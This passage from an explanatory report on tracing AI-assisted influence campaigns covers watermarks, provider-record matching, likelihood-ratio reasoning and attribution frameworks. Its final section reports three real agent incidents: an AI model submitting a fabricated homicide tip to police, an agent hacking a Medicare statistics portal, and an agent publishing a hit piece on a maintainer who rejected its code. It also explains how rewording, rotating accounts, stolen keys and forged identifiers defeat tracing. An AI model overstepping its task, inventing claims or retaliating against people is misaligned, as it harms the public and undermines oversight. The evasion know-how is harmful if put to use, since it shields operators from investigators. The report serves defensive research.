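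The operators resembled one another much more than ordinary agents did and reposted far more of the same material. Analysts already look for both patterns. The researchers therefore advise platforms to watch how accounts behave together instead of judging single posts. But nobody had asked these agents to avoid detection. The tests on Telegram data suggest that a few extra instructions to reword, slow down and drop links would remove much of the evidence.

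Ordinary users' use of AI could make the problem worse. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a model wrote the genuine channels' posts too. The score of the detector that compared meaning fell from perfect to about 0.6, because the simulated genuine channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. Some of the genuine channels it wrongly flagged had picked up and repeated the campaign's story. One model wrote everything, so the simulation exaggerates what would happen on a real platform, but the difficulty would grow as more people let chatbots write their posts.

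### What real accounts on X have done

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American company Two Six Technologies, compares covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The company trained machine-learning models to find accounts that promote either country without declaring a connection to its government, and that either post automatically or misrepresent who runs them.

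The study found no flood of AI content. The accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, and the number active for each country stayed between 5,000 and 11,000. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled on the pro-Russian side and doubled on the pro-Chinese side. The typical pro-Russian account now uses six languages instead of two, probably with the help of AI translation. Accounts on both sides post more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones go quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. Research cited in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) also found that coordinated accounts adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities.

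Two Six Technologies concludes that operators are not widely using AI agents to create accounts, and finds that they are reusing old accounts for new campaigns. This makes creation dates less useful for linking accounts, because accounts bought or built years apart won't have the same date. Reposting patterns remain more useful. Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers wrote much of the material that the rest of the network reposted. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts were original, compared with 10% across the whole network.

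The company's models were right about 86% of the accounts they flagged and found 83% of the accounts they should have flagged. If the 86% rate holds across 10,000 flagged accounts, about 1,400 are errors. The method excludes accounts that post only about another country's politics and accounts created for a single story. It would exclude Marta and might exclude a campaign run by agents. The study is therefore good evidence about persistent accounts that openly favour Russia or China, but weak evidence about the best-hidden accounts.

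This is consistent with Meta's view that behavioural detection still works but will lose some of its advantage. Meta can see logins and devices, while Antonakaki and Ioannidis had only public messages. An operator can reword and stagger posts with little money or effort, but maintaining separate devices, internet connections, hosting and payment methods for sixty-one personas takes money and constant attention. AI agents will therefore most weaken the evidence available to outsiders. An outside investigator should spend less time comparing wording and more time examining domains, tracking codes and files, and should share her findings with the companies that hold the rest of the evidence.

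### From a post to a customer account

An AI company can search its stored outputs for the text of a post. Anthropic did this with four accounts that supplied Russian state media. One of Claude's outputs exactly matched a post on Sputnik Africa's X account, and others appeared with slight changes as headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti.

Edits make it harder to match a text to a company's stored outputs. Krishna and colleagues (2023) describe how a company could search for approximate matches in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The company stores a numerical summary of every output, compares each new text with all of them, and reports a match if the highest similarity passes a threshold. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 300-token answers and another model reword them heavily. The search still recognised 96% of the reworded answers,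 with a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of human texts. Searching for shared words worked better than comparing meanings.

That test searched only 3,000 stored outputs. With 15 million, the search found 97% of reworded texts in the style of books and 80% of those in the style of Wikipedia. When the researchers cut the reworded texts to 20 tokens, the search found less than a quarter of them. Results improved with length and levelled off at about 50 tokens. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a finding that five successive rounds of rewording can cut accuracy by 75%.

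Marta's post has 30 tokens. If the firm pasted it unchanged, the company should find it easily. If the firm's staff reworded it, a search for that post alone might miss it or return strangers who wrote something similar. So the investigator should submit posts from many of the suspect accounts, with their times, and ask whether one customer's outputs match several of them. If the staff translated the posts with another company's tool, a search for shared words would fail, but a search that compares meaning across languages might still work.

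A match between a post and a chatbot company's records can also be planted. Someone who wants to discredit the real nurse could paste her post into the chatbot and tell it to repeat the text, and the records would then contain her exact words as an output. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) proposes a definition of when a company should accept that a text is its own. It assumes a ledger that logs every prompt *x* and response *u*, and a rule *R* that returns 1 for a text that belongs to the company and 0 for any other. Under its soundness condition, if someone chooses a text *y* before the log begins and then tries to plant it with prompts, the chance that R(y) = 1 must be negligible.

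To meet this condition, the rule has to reject any response that the prompt made almost inevitable, as a prompt like "copy this" does, and any stock phrase, which anyone could have chosen in advance. An analyst at the company can apply a rough version of the rule by manually checking that the chatbot produced the words before the post appeared and that the customer had not typed them first.

### Watermarks that carry a customer number

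A company could write a customer number into the watermark instead of giving each customer a separate watermark key. Neither method requires searching anyone's conversations. Researchers call a watermark that carries a message a multi-bit watermark. *PURA* (2026) lists information that such a watermark could record, such as the requesting user, the time and the model version. Each extra bit doubles the number of customers the company can tell apart. Sixteen bits are enough for 65,536 customers and 24 bits for about 16.8 million, while a service with a billion customers would need 30.

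Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, give each number a longer codeword from a secret list and bias the model's word choices so that the text encodes that codeword. A detector reads the bits back, with some errors, and picks the closest codeword on the list. This recovered numbers of 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from 200 tokens. Results were still strong at 127 tokens for base models, which continue a text, but weaker on very short texts from some instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots, because these had fewer plausible words to choose from. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *XMark*, report that earlier methods also become much less accurate on short texts.

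Seven of Marta's posts would supply about 200 tokens, but reading them as one text assumes that one customer wrote them all. If the firm rotates its chatbot accounts, the customer numbers in the watermarks will conflict and the result will be meaningless. A misread number is more dangerous than a missed watermark because it can name an innocent customer. If a company has a million customers and 24-bit numbers, about 6% of the possible numbers belong to someone, so a badly garbled reading has roughly a 6% chance of doing this. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) therefore advises against using such a mark as the only evidence in serious cases.

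This is research so far, and neither Anthropic nor Google describes its watermarks as identifying customers.

### Getting the records before they disappear

Companies have good reasons not to keep everything. Song and Shahabi list the risk of leaking private conversations, the burden of data protection law, and services such as ChatGPT Enterprise that promise some customers "zero data retention", meaning the company does not store their prompts or responses. An operator with such a contract might leave no text to search, but the company would probably still hold sign-up and payment data.

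A journalist can only ask a company to investigate an account, and the company may ban it without ever revealing whose it was. Police and courts can order disclosure, and parties to a lawsuit may seek access to stored outputs. Anyone with these powers should first ask the company to preserve the relevant records, since it may otherwise routinely delete them while lawyers argue about access.

A narrow request is faster and intrudes on fewer people. Marta's would contain the exact text of the posts, their times and time zone, the hash of the picture, and any tool name, time or identifier from a recovered manifest. The reply might include an email address, a phone number, internet addresses and payment details. Each of these may lead to a further request to another company, often in another country.

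### Where the chain breaks

The customer in the records may not be the operator. The Iranian cases involved VPNs and foreign phone numbers, and Anthropic also describes third-party services that masked users' internet addresses. A VPN address leads to the VPN company, which may have thousands of customers using it. Rotating among accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator did with 29 Claude accounts, splits one person's work among many customer records, though a shared template or script can link them.

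A reseller of chatbot access may have one account with the AI company and thousands of customers of its own. If the texts of sixty-one social media accounts all match that one AI account, the social media accounts may have nothing in common except the reseller. The investigator would have to ask the reseller for its records before she could use the match as evidence that one operator runs the accounts.

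A stolen API key can make an innocent company look like the operator. The key is a secret code that lets software use a model and charges the usage to the account holder. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies that make business software and used one for about three weeks in cyberattacks on other organisations. A propagandist could use a stolen key in the same way, and the provider's records would then point to the company it was stolen from. A sudden change in the account's language, working hours or volume of use would be a reason to suspect theft before accusing the customer.

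Even if the records correctly identify the operator, the operator may be a contractor. Anthropic found that private firms increasingly sell influence as a service, which lets the people who order a campaign deny involvement. Marta's marketing firm might appear throughout the AI company's records while the rival party never appears. Evidence about the sponsor usually has to come from money and instructions. Anthropic had both in the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, where it found that the author of the document for Emirati officials had also funded a network of about 300 social media accounts.

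### How companies share what they find

Each company can see a different part of a campaign, so companies exchange indicators that others can look up in their own records, typically domains, account names, internet addresses and hashes. Anthropic published the deployment identifier behind the French network of news sites so that other companies could search for it. Companies can share an identifier, or a tip like the one OpenAI gave Anthropic in the Kenyan case, without handing over customers' conversations.

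Partners also need a common way to record their findings. Tseng and colleagues recommend STIX, a format for exchanging threat information between computer systems, and DISARM, an open catalogue of manipulation techniques. Each DISARM technique has a code, such as T0049 for flooding an information space with content. These codes make reports easier to compare, but a shared code is poor evidence that two campaigns have the same operator, because hundreds of unrelated groups flood comment sections.

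When companies share indicators, one piece of evidence can look like several. If an AI company sends a platform a list of domains, and the platform then removes the accounts that posted them, two companies have acted on one finding. The platform adds independent support only if its own data, such as shared devices or logins, also links the accounts. Indicators also go out of date, because domains expire and internet addresses pass to new customers, so each should include the dates when it was observed.

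### The privacy objection

Any method that can trace Marta's operators could also trace the real nurse. If she asked a chatbot to tidy an anonymous complaint about her hospital, and the chatbot added a watermark with her customer number, anyone with the detector and the customer list could identify her. That might be an employee of the AI company, a hacker, or a government with a court order. The danger is realistic, because Anthropic's 2026 report also describes state-aligned users who had Claude profile dissidents and exiled journalists.

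One response is to make the number meaningless to outsiders. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking* recommends anonymising or encrypting the message and telling users it is there. A company could also change each customer's number every month and later delete the old list. This protects the nurse from a stranger who obtains the detector, but not from anyone who can get the list before it is deleted.

Another reply is that watermarks protect privacy better than archives of conversations do. *SAEMark* (2025) presents a watermark tied to a user as a way to trace text without storing sensitive content, and Song and Shahabi argue that a fixed key can replace a growing archive. An archive can do more harm if it leaks, and Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a public search tool could let someone test a guess about what a person wrote. But a customer can ask a company to delete an archive, whereas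 the number that a watermark embeds in a published text stays there as long as copies exist.

Huang and colleagues worry that people might use detectors beyond their purpose. For example, a compliance team allowed to check a firm's published reports might start scanning employees' internal documents. Huang and colleagues propose keys that work only on certain subjects, which would limit such misuse. These keys would not help the nurse if her complaint fell within a subject that the key holder is allowed to test.

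Watermarking text with customer numbers seems a poor trade-off against influence operations. Posts are short, and operators can reword them, rotate accounts or use stolen keys. Honest users do none of this, so the watermark would identify them most reliably. A company would intrude on fewer people by searching the records it already keeps for particular posts, with outside review. It could narrow the search further by reporting only customers whose outputs match posts from several of the suspect accounts, which would include a marketing firm running those accounts but exclude a nurse who wrote one complaint.

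## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

An investigator who has followed Marta's campaign this far may have a watermark in the corridor picture, some links between accounts, and an AI company's reply about one of its customers. She now has to decide which claim each of these bears on and how much it should change her mind. All the numbers in her case are illustrative.

### What one test result is worth

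Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, propose rules of evidence for AI-generated media and give the standard formula for using a likelihood ratio:

P(H | E) = Λ P(H) / (Λ P(H) + 1 − P(H))

Here P(H) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, P(H | E) is its probability afterwards, and Λ is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The calculation is quicker with odds, because the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by Λ.

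Suppose the investigator thinks, before any test, that there is a 20% chance an AI tool made the corridor picture, or odds of 1 to 4. She assumes that AI companies mark 40% of such pictures at creation and that 30% of the marks survive until a file reaches her, so a detector will find a mark in 12% of AI pictures. She also assumes that the detector wrongly reports a mark in 0.1% of pictures no AI tool has touched, the false-alarm rate at which Google set the threshold in its own tests.

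A positive result is 120 times as likely from an AI picture (12%) as from an untouched one (0.1%). It turns odds of 1 to 4 into 30 to 1, which raises the probability that the picture is AI-made from 20% to about 97%. A negative result lowers that probability only from 20% to about 18%, because AI pictures give one 88% of the time and untouched pictures 99.9% of the time, a ratio of about 0.88.

To someone holding a positive result, a detector's false-alarm rate matters more than how many marks it catches. If the rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the ratio would be 12 and the probability 75%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 untouched pictures similar to Marta's and no false alarms. An investigator who cannot find such a test should do the calculation with both rates and report both results.

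She might base the starting figure of 20% on the share of AI pictures among similar posts, and an editor might also think that too high. If she publishes the ratio separately, the editor can apply it to a different starting figure.

### Screening a whole platform

A flag from the same test is much less reliable when a platform tests every account. Suppose a platform has a million accounts run by people and 500 run by AI, and it tests one picture from each. It will wrongly flag about 1,000 human accounts and correctly flag 60 AI-run ones, so a flagged account has only about a 6% chance of being AI-run. The chance is this low because the starting odds are now 1 to 2,000, though the ratio is still 120.

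Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that none of the million people uses AI. If 5% of them post an AI picture, the detector will correctly find marks in another 6,000 pictures, but those marks don't show who runs the account, and fewer than one flagged account in a hundred will be AI-run.

Testing ten pictures from each account and flagging only those with at least two marked pictures would help. If nobody used AI for honest purposes and the errors were independent, the platform would wrongly flag about 45 human accounts and rightly flag about 170 of the 500. But a person who tidies every photograph with the same AI tool may have ten marked pictures, and the stricter rule would still flag that person's account.

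Screening can therefore suggest whom to investigate. If Marta's name came from screening, the investigator has already used the mark that put her on the list and must not count it again.

### From the generator to the operator

Suppose an investigator is certain which company's tool made the picture. She suspects one marketing firm out of twenty organisations that could plausibly have run the campaign, so she starts with a 5% probability that the firm is responsible. If the firm would have used this tool 50% of the time and the others 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7, which raises her estimate from 5% to 8%.

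A match in the provider's records is far stronger evidence. Suppose the company confirms that a customer account registered to the firm requested the corridor picture and a dozen others, each a few minutes before one of the sixty-one accounts posted it. If the firm ran the campaign, the analyst puts the chance of finding such a match at 40%, since its staff might have used private accounts or another tool. If the firm did not run it, a match would mean that somebody had stolen its access or used it for other reasons, and she puts the chance of that at 1 in 500. The likelihood ratio is therefore 200, which raises her estimate of the probability that the firm ran the campaign from 5% to 91%.

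| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark found; claim: AI made the picture | 12% | 0.1% | 120 | 20% | 97% |
| No watermark found; same claim | 88% | 99.9% | 0.88 | 20% | 18% |
| Watermark found in mass screening; claim: AI runs the account | 12% | 0.1% | 120 | 0.05% | 6% |
| Tool known for certain; claim: the firm ran Marta | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 5% | 8% |
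| Match in provider records; same claim | 40% | 0.2% | 200 | 5% | 91% |

The one-in-500 figure is the weakest in the table because no laboratory can measure it. If the firm lets its clients use its AI account, one in 50 might be closer, which would make the ratio 20 and the probability about 51%. Finding out who had the password would help settle the case more than any number of further watermark tests.

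### Evidence that repeats itself

Multiplying the 1.7 for the tool by the 200 for the records, which would give 95%, counts the finding about the tool twice. A company can have a record of making the picture only if its tool made it, so the records already include that finding. Ratios can safely be multiplied only if, whichever explanation is true, learning one piece of evidence would not make the other more likely.

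The error can be much larger. An account flagged in the mass screening starts at odds of 1 to 2,000. If a second checker also finds the mark, multiplying the two ratios of 120 gives a probability of 88%. But if the checkers share their technology, so that the second repeats nine in ten of the first one's mistakes, the second result has a ratio of only about 1.1 and the probability is still about 6%.

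Published attributions sometimes treat signals as separate evidence when they could have a common source. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by NATO's strategic communications centre and its Ukrainian counterpart, examines the website of a foundation set up by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. It lists a registrar popular with Russian operations, an owner shown only as "Private Person", a server address shared with about 1,700 other sites, and free security certificates. The study accepts that each feature can be innocent but says that together they increase confidence. They may increase it very little, since anyone who buys a cheap Russian hosting package could end up with all four. The known tie to Prigozhin is much better evidence.

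The study also describes a sounder practice, which researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used to find websites that helped the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik get around EU sanctions. They counted a website only if it matched known ones on at least two technical indicators, such as a server address and a Google Analytics tracking code. A shared hosting company could explain a matching server address but not a matching tracking code.

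Separate reports can repeat one another too. Pamment and Smith (2022) reviewed 59 research reports in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*. Of these, 26 cited somebody else's attribution and another ten added evidence to somebody else's. Platforms often tell a few trusted research teams about a takedown in advance and suggest public examples to look at, without sharing the technical data.

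### Who could have planted it

An opponent may have planted the evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks it 40 times as likely that a rival party is behind a campaign as that an enemy is framing the party. She then finds the party's name in the properties of a file on the campaign's website. If real operators leave such a trace one time in twenty and framers always do, the odds against a frame-up fall from 40:1 to 2:1. If these are the only two explanations, the probability that the party was behind the campaign falls from 98% to 67%. The name is good evidence against any third explanation, but it should make her take a frame-up more seriously.

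Not every careless clue is a trick. The operators in the 2026 takedown reports uploaded staff reports and told chatbots where they worked. If half of real operators are that careless, the odds fall only to 20 to 1. How suspicious a clue should look therefore depends on how often real operators make the same mistake, and the cases of those who were caught can only suggest that rate.

It also helps to ask what planting each clue would cost.

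| Evidence | Who could plant it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign phrases, slogans, an author's name in a file | Anyone | A few minutes |
| An AI tool's watermark or credential | Anyone who can use the tool | An account; forging the mark without the tool is harder |
| A camera's or news agency's signature | Someone with a stolen signing key, or who knows of a flaw in a device | Skill and money; the 2026 proposal for courts assumes a budget under $50,000 for a stolen key |
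| A match in provider records | Someone with the customer's password or API key, or an insider at the company | Access that lasts as long as the campaign, with requests timed to the posts |
| Payments, contracts, old registrations | Someone who can move money or sign in another's name | Fraud against several institutions, some of it before the campaign |

The hardest evidence to plant is what unconnected organisations recorded before anyone had a reason to frame the firm, such as a bank transfer or a domain registration from the previous year. Smith and colleagues consider financial traces among the strongest indicators because money is harder to disguise than content or behaviour, but they add that people working from public sources can rarely get these traces.

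Motive is weak evidence of who ran a campaign. Pamment and Smith find it useful to ask who benefits, but warn that operators can design a campaign to look like somebody else's. The investigator should also ask how a clue came to light. If an anonymous account drew her attention to the party's name in the file, she should investigate that account too. A planted mark may also target an honest person, and Young and colleagues point to a rising trend of people using AI detector results to dismiss authentic content.

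### Published frameworks for attribution

Pamment and Smith's framework sorts evidence into a grid. The columns are technical evidence, behavioural evidence, contextual evidence (such as language and political timing) and a legal and ethical assessment. The rows are open, proprietary and classified sources. An analyst marks cells as high, medium or low confidence. In one worked example, a journalist connects accounts to a public relations company through a web domain. The open technical evidence is rated high, and the behavioural and contextual evidence are rated medium.

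On this grid, a watermark read with a public checker counts as open technical evidence and a customer's prompts as proprietary evidence, so readers can quickly see whether a case depends on public material or on one company's word. But the grid has no rule for combining cells, so three high ratings could all come from a single underlying fact.

Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) and *A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) build on this work. Smith and colleagues tested the approach on Russian operations around Ukraine. They conclude that a strong attribution must draw on independent indicators from at least two categories of evidence, state its gaps and give a range of confidence. For state involvement they adapt a scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. Its steps include "state-encouraged",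 "state-shaped" (the government gives informal support), "state-coordinated" and "state-ordered", and the last step covers operations that government staff run themselves. The scale is more precise than "Kremlin-backed", which could mean any of these steps.

The analysts' main example is a campaign that accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption. They conclude with high confidence that it was state-shaped to state-coordinated, though they admit having no payment records or contracts. Part of their reasoning is circular. They classed incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because the stories matched Kremlin propaganda, then counted that match as high-confidence contextual evidence. The coordinated posting and the instructions from a group called the Digital Army of Russia are better evidence, because the analysts did not use them to select the incidents.

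The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, defines an "information manipulation set" as the digital footprint of a persistent activity that presumably comes from one actor, who may be unknown (EEAS, 2026). An analyst can thus report that several campaigns belong together without naming anyone. EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China, leaving about two-thirds with no named actor. EEAS cautions that its sample is selective, so these shares do not measure how active each country is.

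The EEAS uses its Exposure Matrix to classify the channels that spread the material as official state channels, state-controlled outlets, channels with a hidden link to a state, or channels aligned with one. The matrix is meant to establish precise terminology, according to the EEAS's *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations*. EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project against disinformation, explains that analysts can attribute the first three types to a state, but not necessarily the aligned channels. For example, a local website that always agrees with Moscow may have no link to the Russian state.

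Identifying who ran an influence operation is also separate from holding a state legally responsible for it. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) distinguishes technical attribution, which means gathering evidence to identify a culprit, from attribution under the law of state responsibility. An investigator could prove that a contractor ran a campaign and still lack what a court would need to treat the contractor's acts as the state's.

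### A proposed threshold for courts and commanders

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva go further than the other frameworks by setting numerical thresholds. For a court to admit a file, they propose requiring a likelihood ratio of at least 10 in favour of it being what the party presenting it says it is. For military decisions, they set the minimum probability that the material is authentic at 70% for a reversible response without force, 85% for force in uninhabited areas and 95% for force where civilians live.

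Researchers tested credentials, watermarks and a combined score on 12,000 AI-generated pictures, recordings and videos, which they altered in six ways. They set the detectors to flag 0.1% of natural media. Credentials alone identified 99.8% of unaltered files but none after ordinary compression or platform processing. The combined score did better.

| What happened to the file | Found by the combined score | Ratio at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
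|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compression, cropping or platform processing | 92.1% | 921 |
| Another AI model redrew it | 78.4% | 784 |
| An attack designed to remove watermarks | 41.3% | 413 |

The ratios in the last column follow from the definition, and all are far above 10. The paper instead computes L/(1−L) from the combined score, L. This is not a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out the false-alarm rate. With the paper's weights for courts (0.60, 0.30 and 0.10), a file that passed every check perfectly would score 0.748, which gives a ratio of about 3, so no file could reach 10. Yet the paper reports that the system meets the court threshold after ordinary processing and after redrawing.

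The test results are also limited because the combination rule assumes that the sources are independent and the tests leave out stolen signing keys. An operator's picture may have only one of the marks, or none.

The thresholds still rest on a principle worth keeping, that the required certainty should rise with the harm a mistake would do. A platform that can restore an account next week might suspend it at 70% certainty, but a newspaper about to name a private firm should require much more. A likelihood ratio of 10 is a low bar, suited to deciding whether a jury may see a piece of evidence. It raises a 5% suspicion to only 34%.

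### Wording confidence

Words like "likely" and "high confidence" mean different things to different readers. Smith and colleagues compare five scales, and a probability of 70% is "medium" on one and "high" on two others. They rate their own conclusion about the corruption campaign "High (≥80%)", which would be "very high" on two of those scales. An investigator can avoid this problem by printing the range next to the word. The British government's yardstick, for example, defines "highly likely" as 80–90%.

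She should also give each level its own sentence and its own range. Suppose she is 95% sure that the accounts belong together, 90% sure that the firm ran them if they do, and 80% sure that the rival party paid if the firm ran them. The chance that all three are true is about 68%. A single sentence saying that a party-funded firm "very likely" ran the network would hide this uncertainty.

Tseng and colleagues similarly test an AI agent's findings by breaking each one into small claims, turning each claim into a condition that a program can check, and comparing the result with accounts already labelled as genuine or false. An investigator can do this by hand. For example, a critic can count how many of the sixty-one accounts posted a picture within ten minutes of the request for it, but can't test the claim that "the accounts behaved suspiciously".

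The choice of verb matters too. "Linked to" can mean anything from shared ownership to a shared opinion, so an analyst should write "paid", "registered" or "requested" if she can support it. If she can't, Smith and colleagues' template is useful because it requires a confidence range for each major claim, the categories of evidence behind it and a short account of the gaps.

### What to publish, and how outsiders can check a company's claim

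The investigator can publish most of what she collected herself, including archived copies of posts, file hashes, the detector's full, dated output, her control tests and the domains she examined. She should include results that did not fit, such as accounts with no match, but leave out customers' personal details and the names of possible bystanders. It also helps to say who else holds a copy of each item, so readers know where to check.

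Pamment and Smith think it unrealistic to expect companies to publish their raw records, so they ask for consistent statements of method, criteria and confidence, which would let others compare cases. Smith and colleagues also propose secure research environments where vetted investigators could query platform data without taking it away.

A blind test would check a company's claim more directly. The investigator mixes 50 posts from the suspect accounts with 300 from accounts she has good reason to think genuine. The 300 must resemble the suspect posts in length, language and subject, or the test will be too easy. An auditor at the company searches for all 350 without knowing which are which. If one customer's outputs match 40 of the suspect posts and none of the 300, she can be about 95% confident that the method wrongly matches fewer than 1% of genuine posts like these. A good result would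 support the match but would not show who was using the customer's account.

A company can also publish a hash of its evidence file on the day it announces a takedown. A court or an auditor can later use the hash to check whether the file has changed since then. That matters because Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge takedowns and regulators' decisions in court.

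### A sample finding

Suppose the blind test went well, and the investigator has traced the payment for the AI account. Her finding might read as follows.

| Level | Finding | Confidence | Basis and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | An AI tool made or altered the picture of the hospital corridor. | Almost certain (95% or more) | A public checker found a watermark twice and gave correct results on two control pictures. The hospital says it has no such corridor. |
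| Generator | Company A's image tool produced it. | Almost certain (95% or more) | The watermark is company A's, and the company found the picture in its records. |
| Customer account | One customer of company A requested this picture and 70 others that the network posted. | Highly likely (80–90%) | Requests came minutes before the posts. Only the company and its auditor have seen the records. |
| Network | The same people controlled Marta's account and 48 of the other sixty. | Highly likely (80–90%) | Request times, and a batch of accounts renamed in the same minute. There is too little evidence about the other twelve. |
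| Operator | Staff of the marketing firm ran these 49 accounts. | Likely (55–75%) | The firm paid for the customer account, and its phone number appears in the campaign website's registration from a year earlier. The firm says that a former employee kept the password. |
| Sponsor | No finding. | None stated | The posts favoured the rival party, but no payment, contract or instruction connects the party to them. |

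A newspaper with room for two sentences could print: "Forty-nine accounts, very probably under common control, used AI-made pictures to attack the health minister. A marketing firm probably ran them, though it denies this, and we do not know whether anyone paid it to do so."

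## What it would take to trace autonomous agents

The sample finding about Marta's network depends on requests people made by hand. Suppose the marketing firm instead gives Marta's account to an AI agent for the nine days before the election. The agent follows two hundred local nurses, votes in a newspaper's online poll, joins a patients' group, sends private messages, signs up to a petition site, buys a small advertisement and posts a single picture.

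Only the picture has much room for a watermark. A follow or a vote has no pixels or wording in which to embed one. A sign-up form has mostly fixed answers. A private message may be one sentence long, and outsiders never see it. The advertisement leaves a payment record, which identifies a card but not the software that used it. If the agent reposts a genuine photograph of a crowded ward, a detector will correctly find no mark, and the investigator will still not know that software chose the photograph and when to post it.

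She therefore needs evidence about the action itself. She has to know which particular run of an agent acted, not just which model was behind it. She also needs to know who gave the agent its task, whether the task included what it did, and which company ran it, since that company can look up the customer and stop the agent. The record of all this has to outlast the session, because an agent can finish its work and shut down within minutes.

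### Three agents that were hard to trace

At about 11.30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and one page had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model claimed to remember someone matching the description, though the page gave no description.

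Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip. They later found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

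The message was about thirty words long, too short for a useful watermark test, and Anthropic had not yet announced its text watermark. The message should still have been easy to trace, because Anthropic made the model, ran it and set the task, and so held all the relevant records.

The Australian case took about as long. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

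OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports that the prime minister publicly objected to how long OpenAI had taken.

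In the third case, no company has come forward. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, citing a rule that contributions must come from people, according to a press report listed in the AI Incident Database. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him. Willison (2026) judged that the agent was running on OpenClaw, agent software that people install and run themselves.

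The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* describes how the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. Nobody claimed responsibility at first, and the agent kept working on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. In mid-February its operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder reports that he called the agent a "social experiment", said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, and apologised.

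If the agent's anonymous operator is telling the truth, he authorised the agent but not the attack. His instructions to the agent and its logs would show whether this is true, but he probably holds the best copy of both, and outsiders have only his confession.

| Case | Agent acted | Company knew | Affected party learnt who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September, after 72 days | 7 October, after 81 days |
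| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, within 54 days | Emailed on 10 September, after 83 days |
| Matplotlib | February | No company identified | Operator came forward within weeks, still unnamed |

The delays had different causes. In Philadelphia, 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew anything, so a strict reporting deadline would have saved at most nine days. In Australia, a deadline could have saved about a month. Either delay would be far too long against a campaign like Marta's, with nine days to run.

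None of these agents was part of an influence operation, and nobody behind them seems to have tried to hide an agent's identity from the authorities. A hostile operator would make tracing harder, so these cases show roughly how well tracing works when the people responsible are cooperative or careless.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier is a serial number for one running agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in detail. It assigns each identifier to an "instance", roughly one user's chat session, rather than to the underlying model. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, and it includes or links to attributes such as the system's documentation and a list of past incidents.

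The most useful attribute for tracing a campaign is a record of which agent created which. An agent often starts other agents to share the work. In one example, a user tells an agent to run a personalised influence campaign, and the agent creates a separate agent for each person it wants to persuade. If every new identifier links back to the original, an investigator who catches one agent can find the rest, which in the case of Marta's agent would be its parent and sixty siblings.

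An identifier is only useful if nobody can fake it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to a website, which encrypted connections address, or invent one and claim that a respectable company issued it, which digital signatures address. An attacker could also attach a genuine identifier to a different agent. To counter this, Chan and colleagues suggest binding the identifier to each output, much as a content credential is bound to a file.

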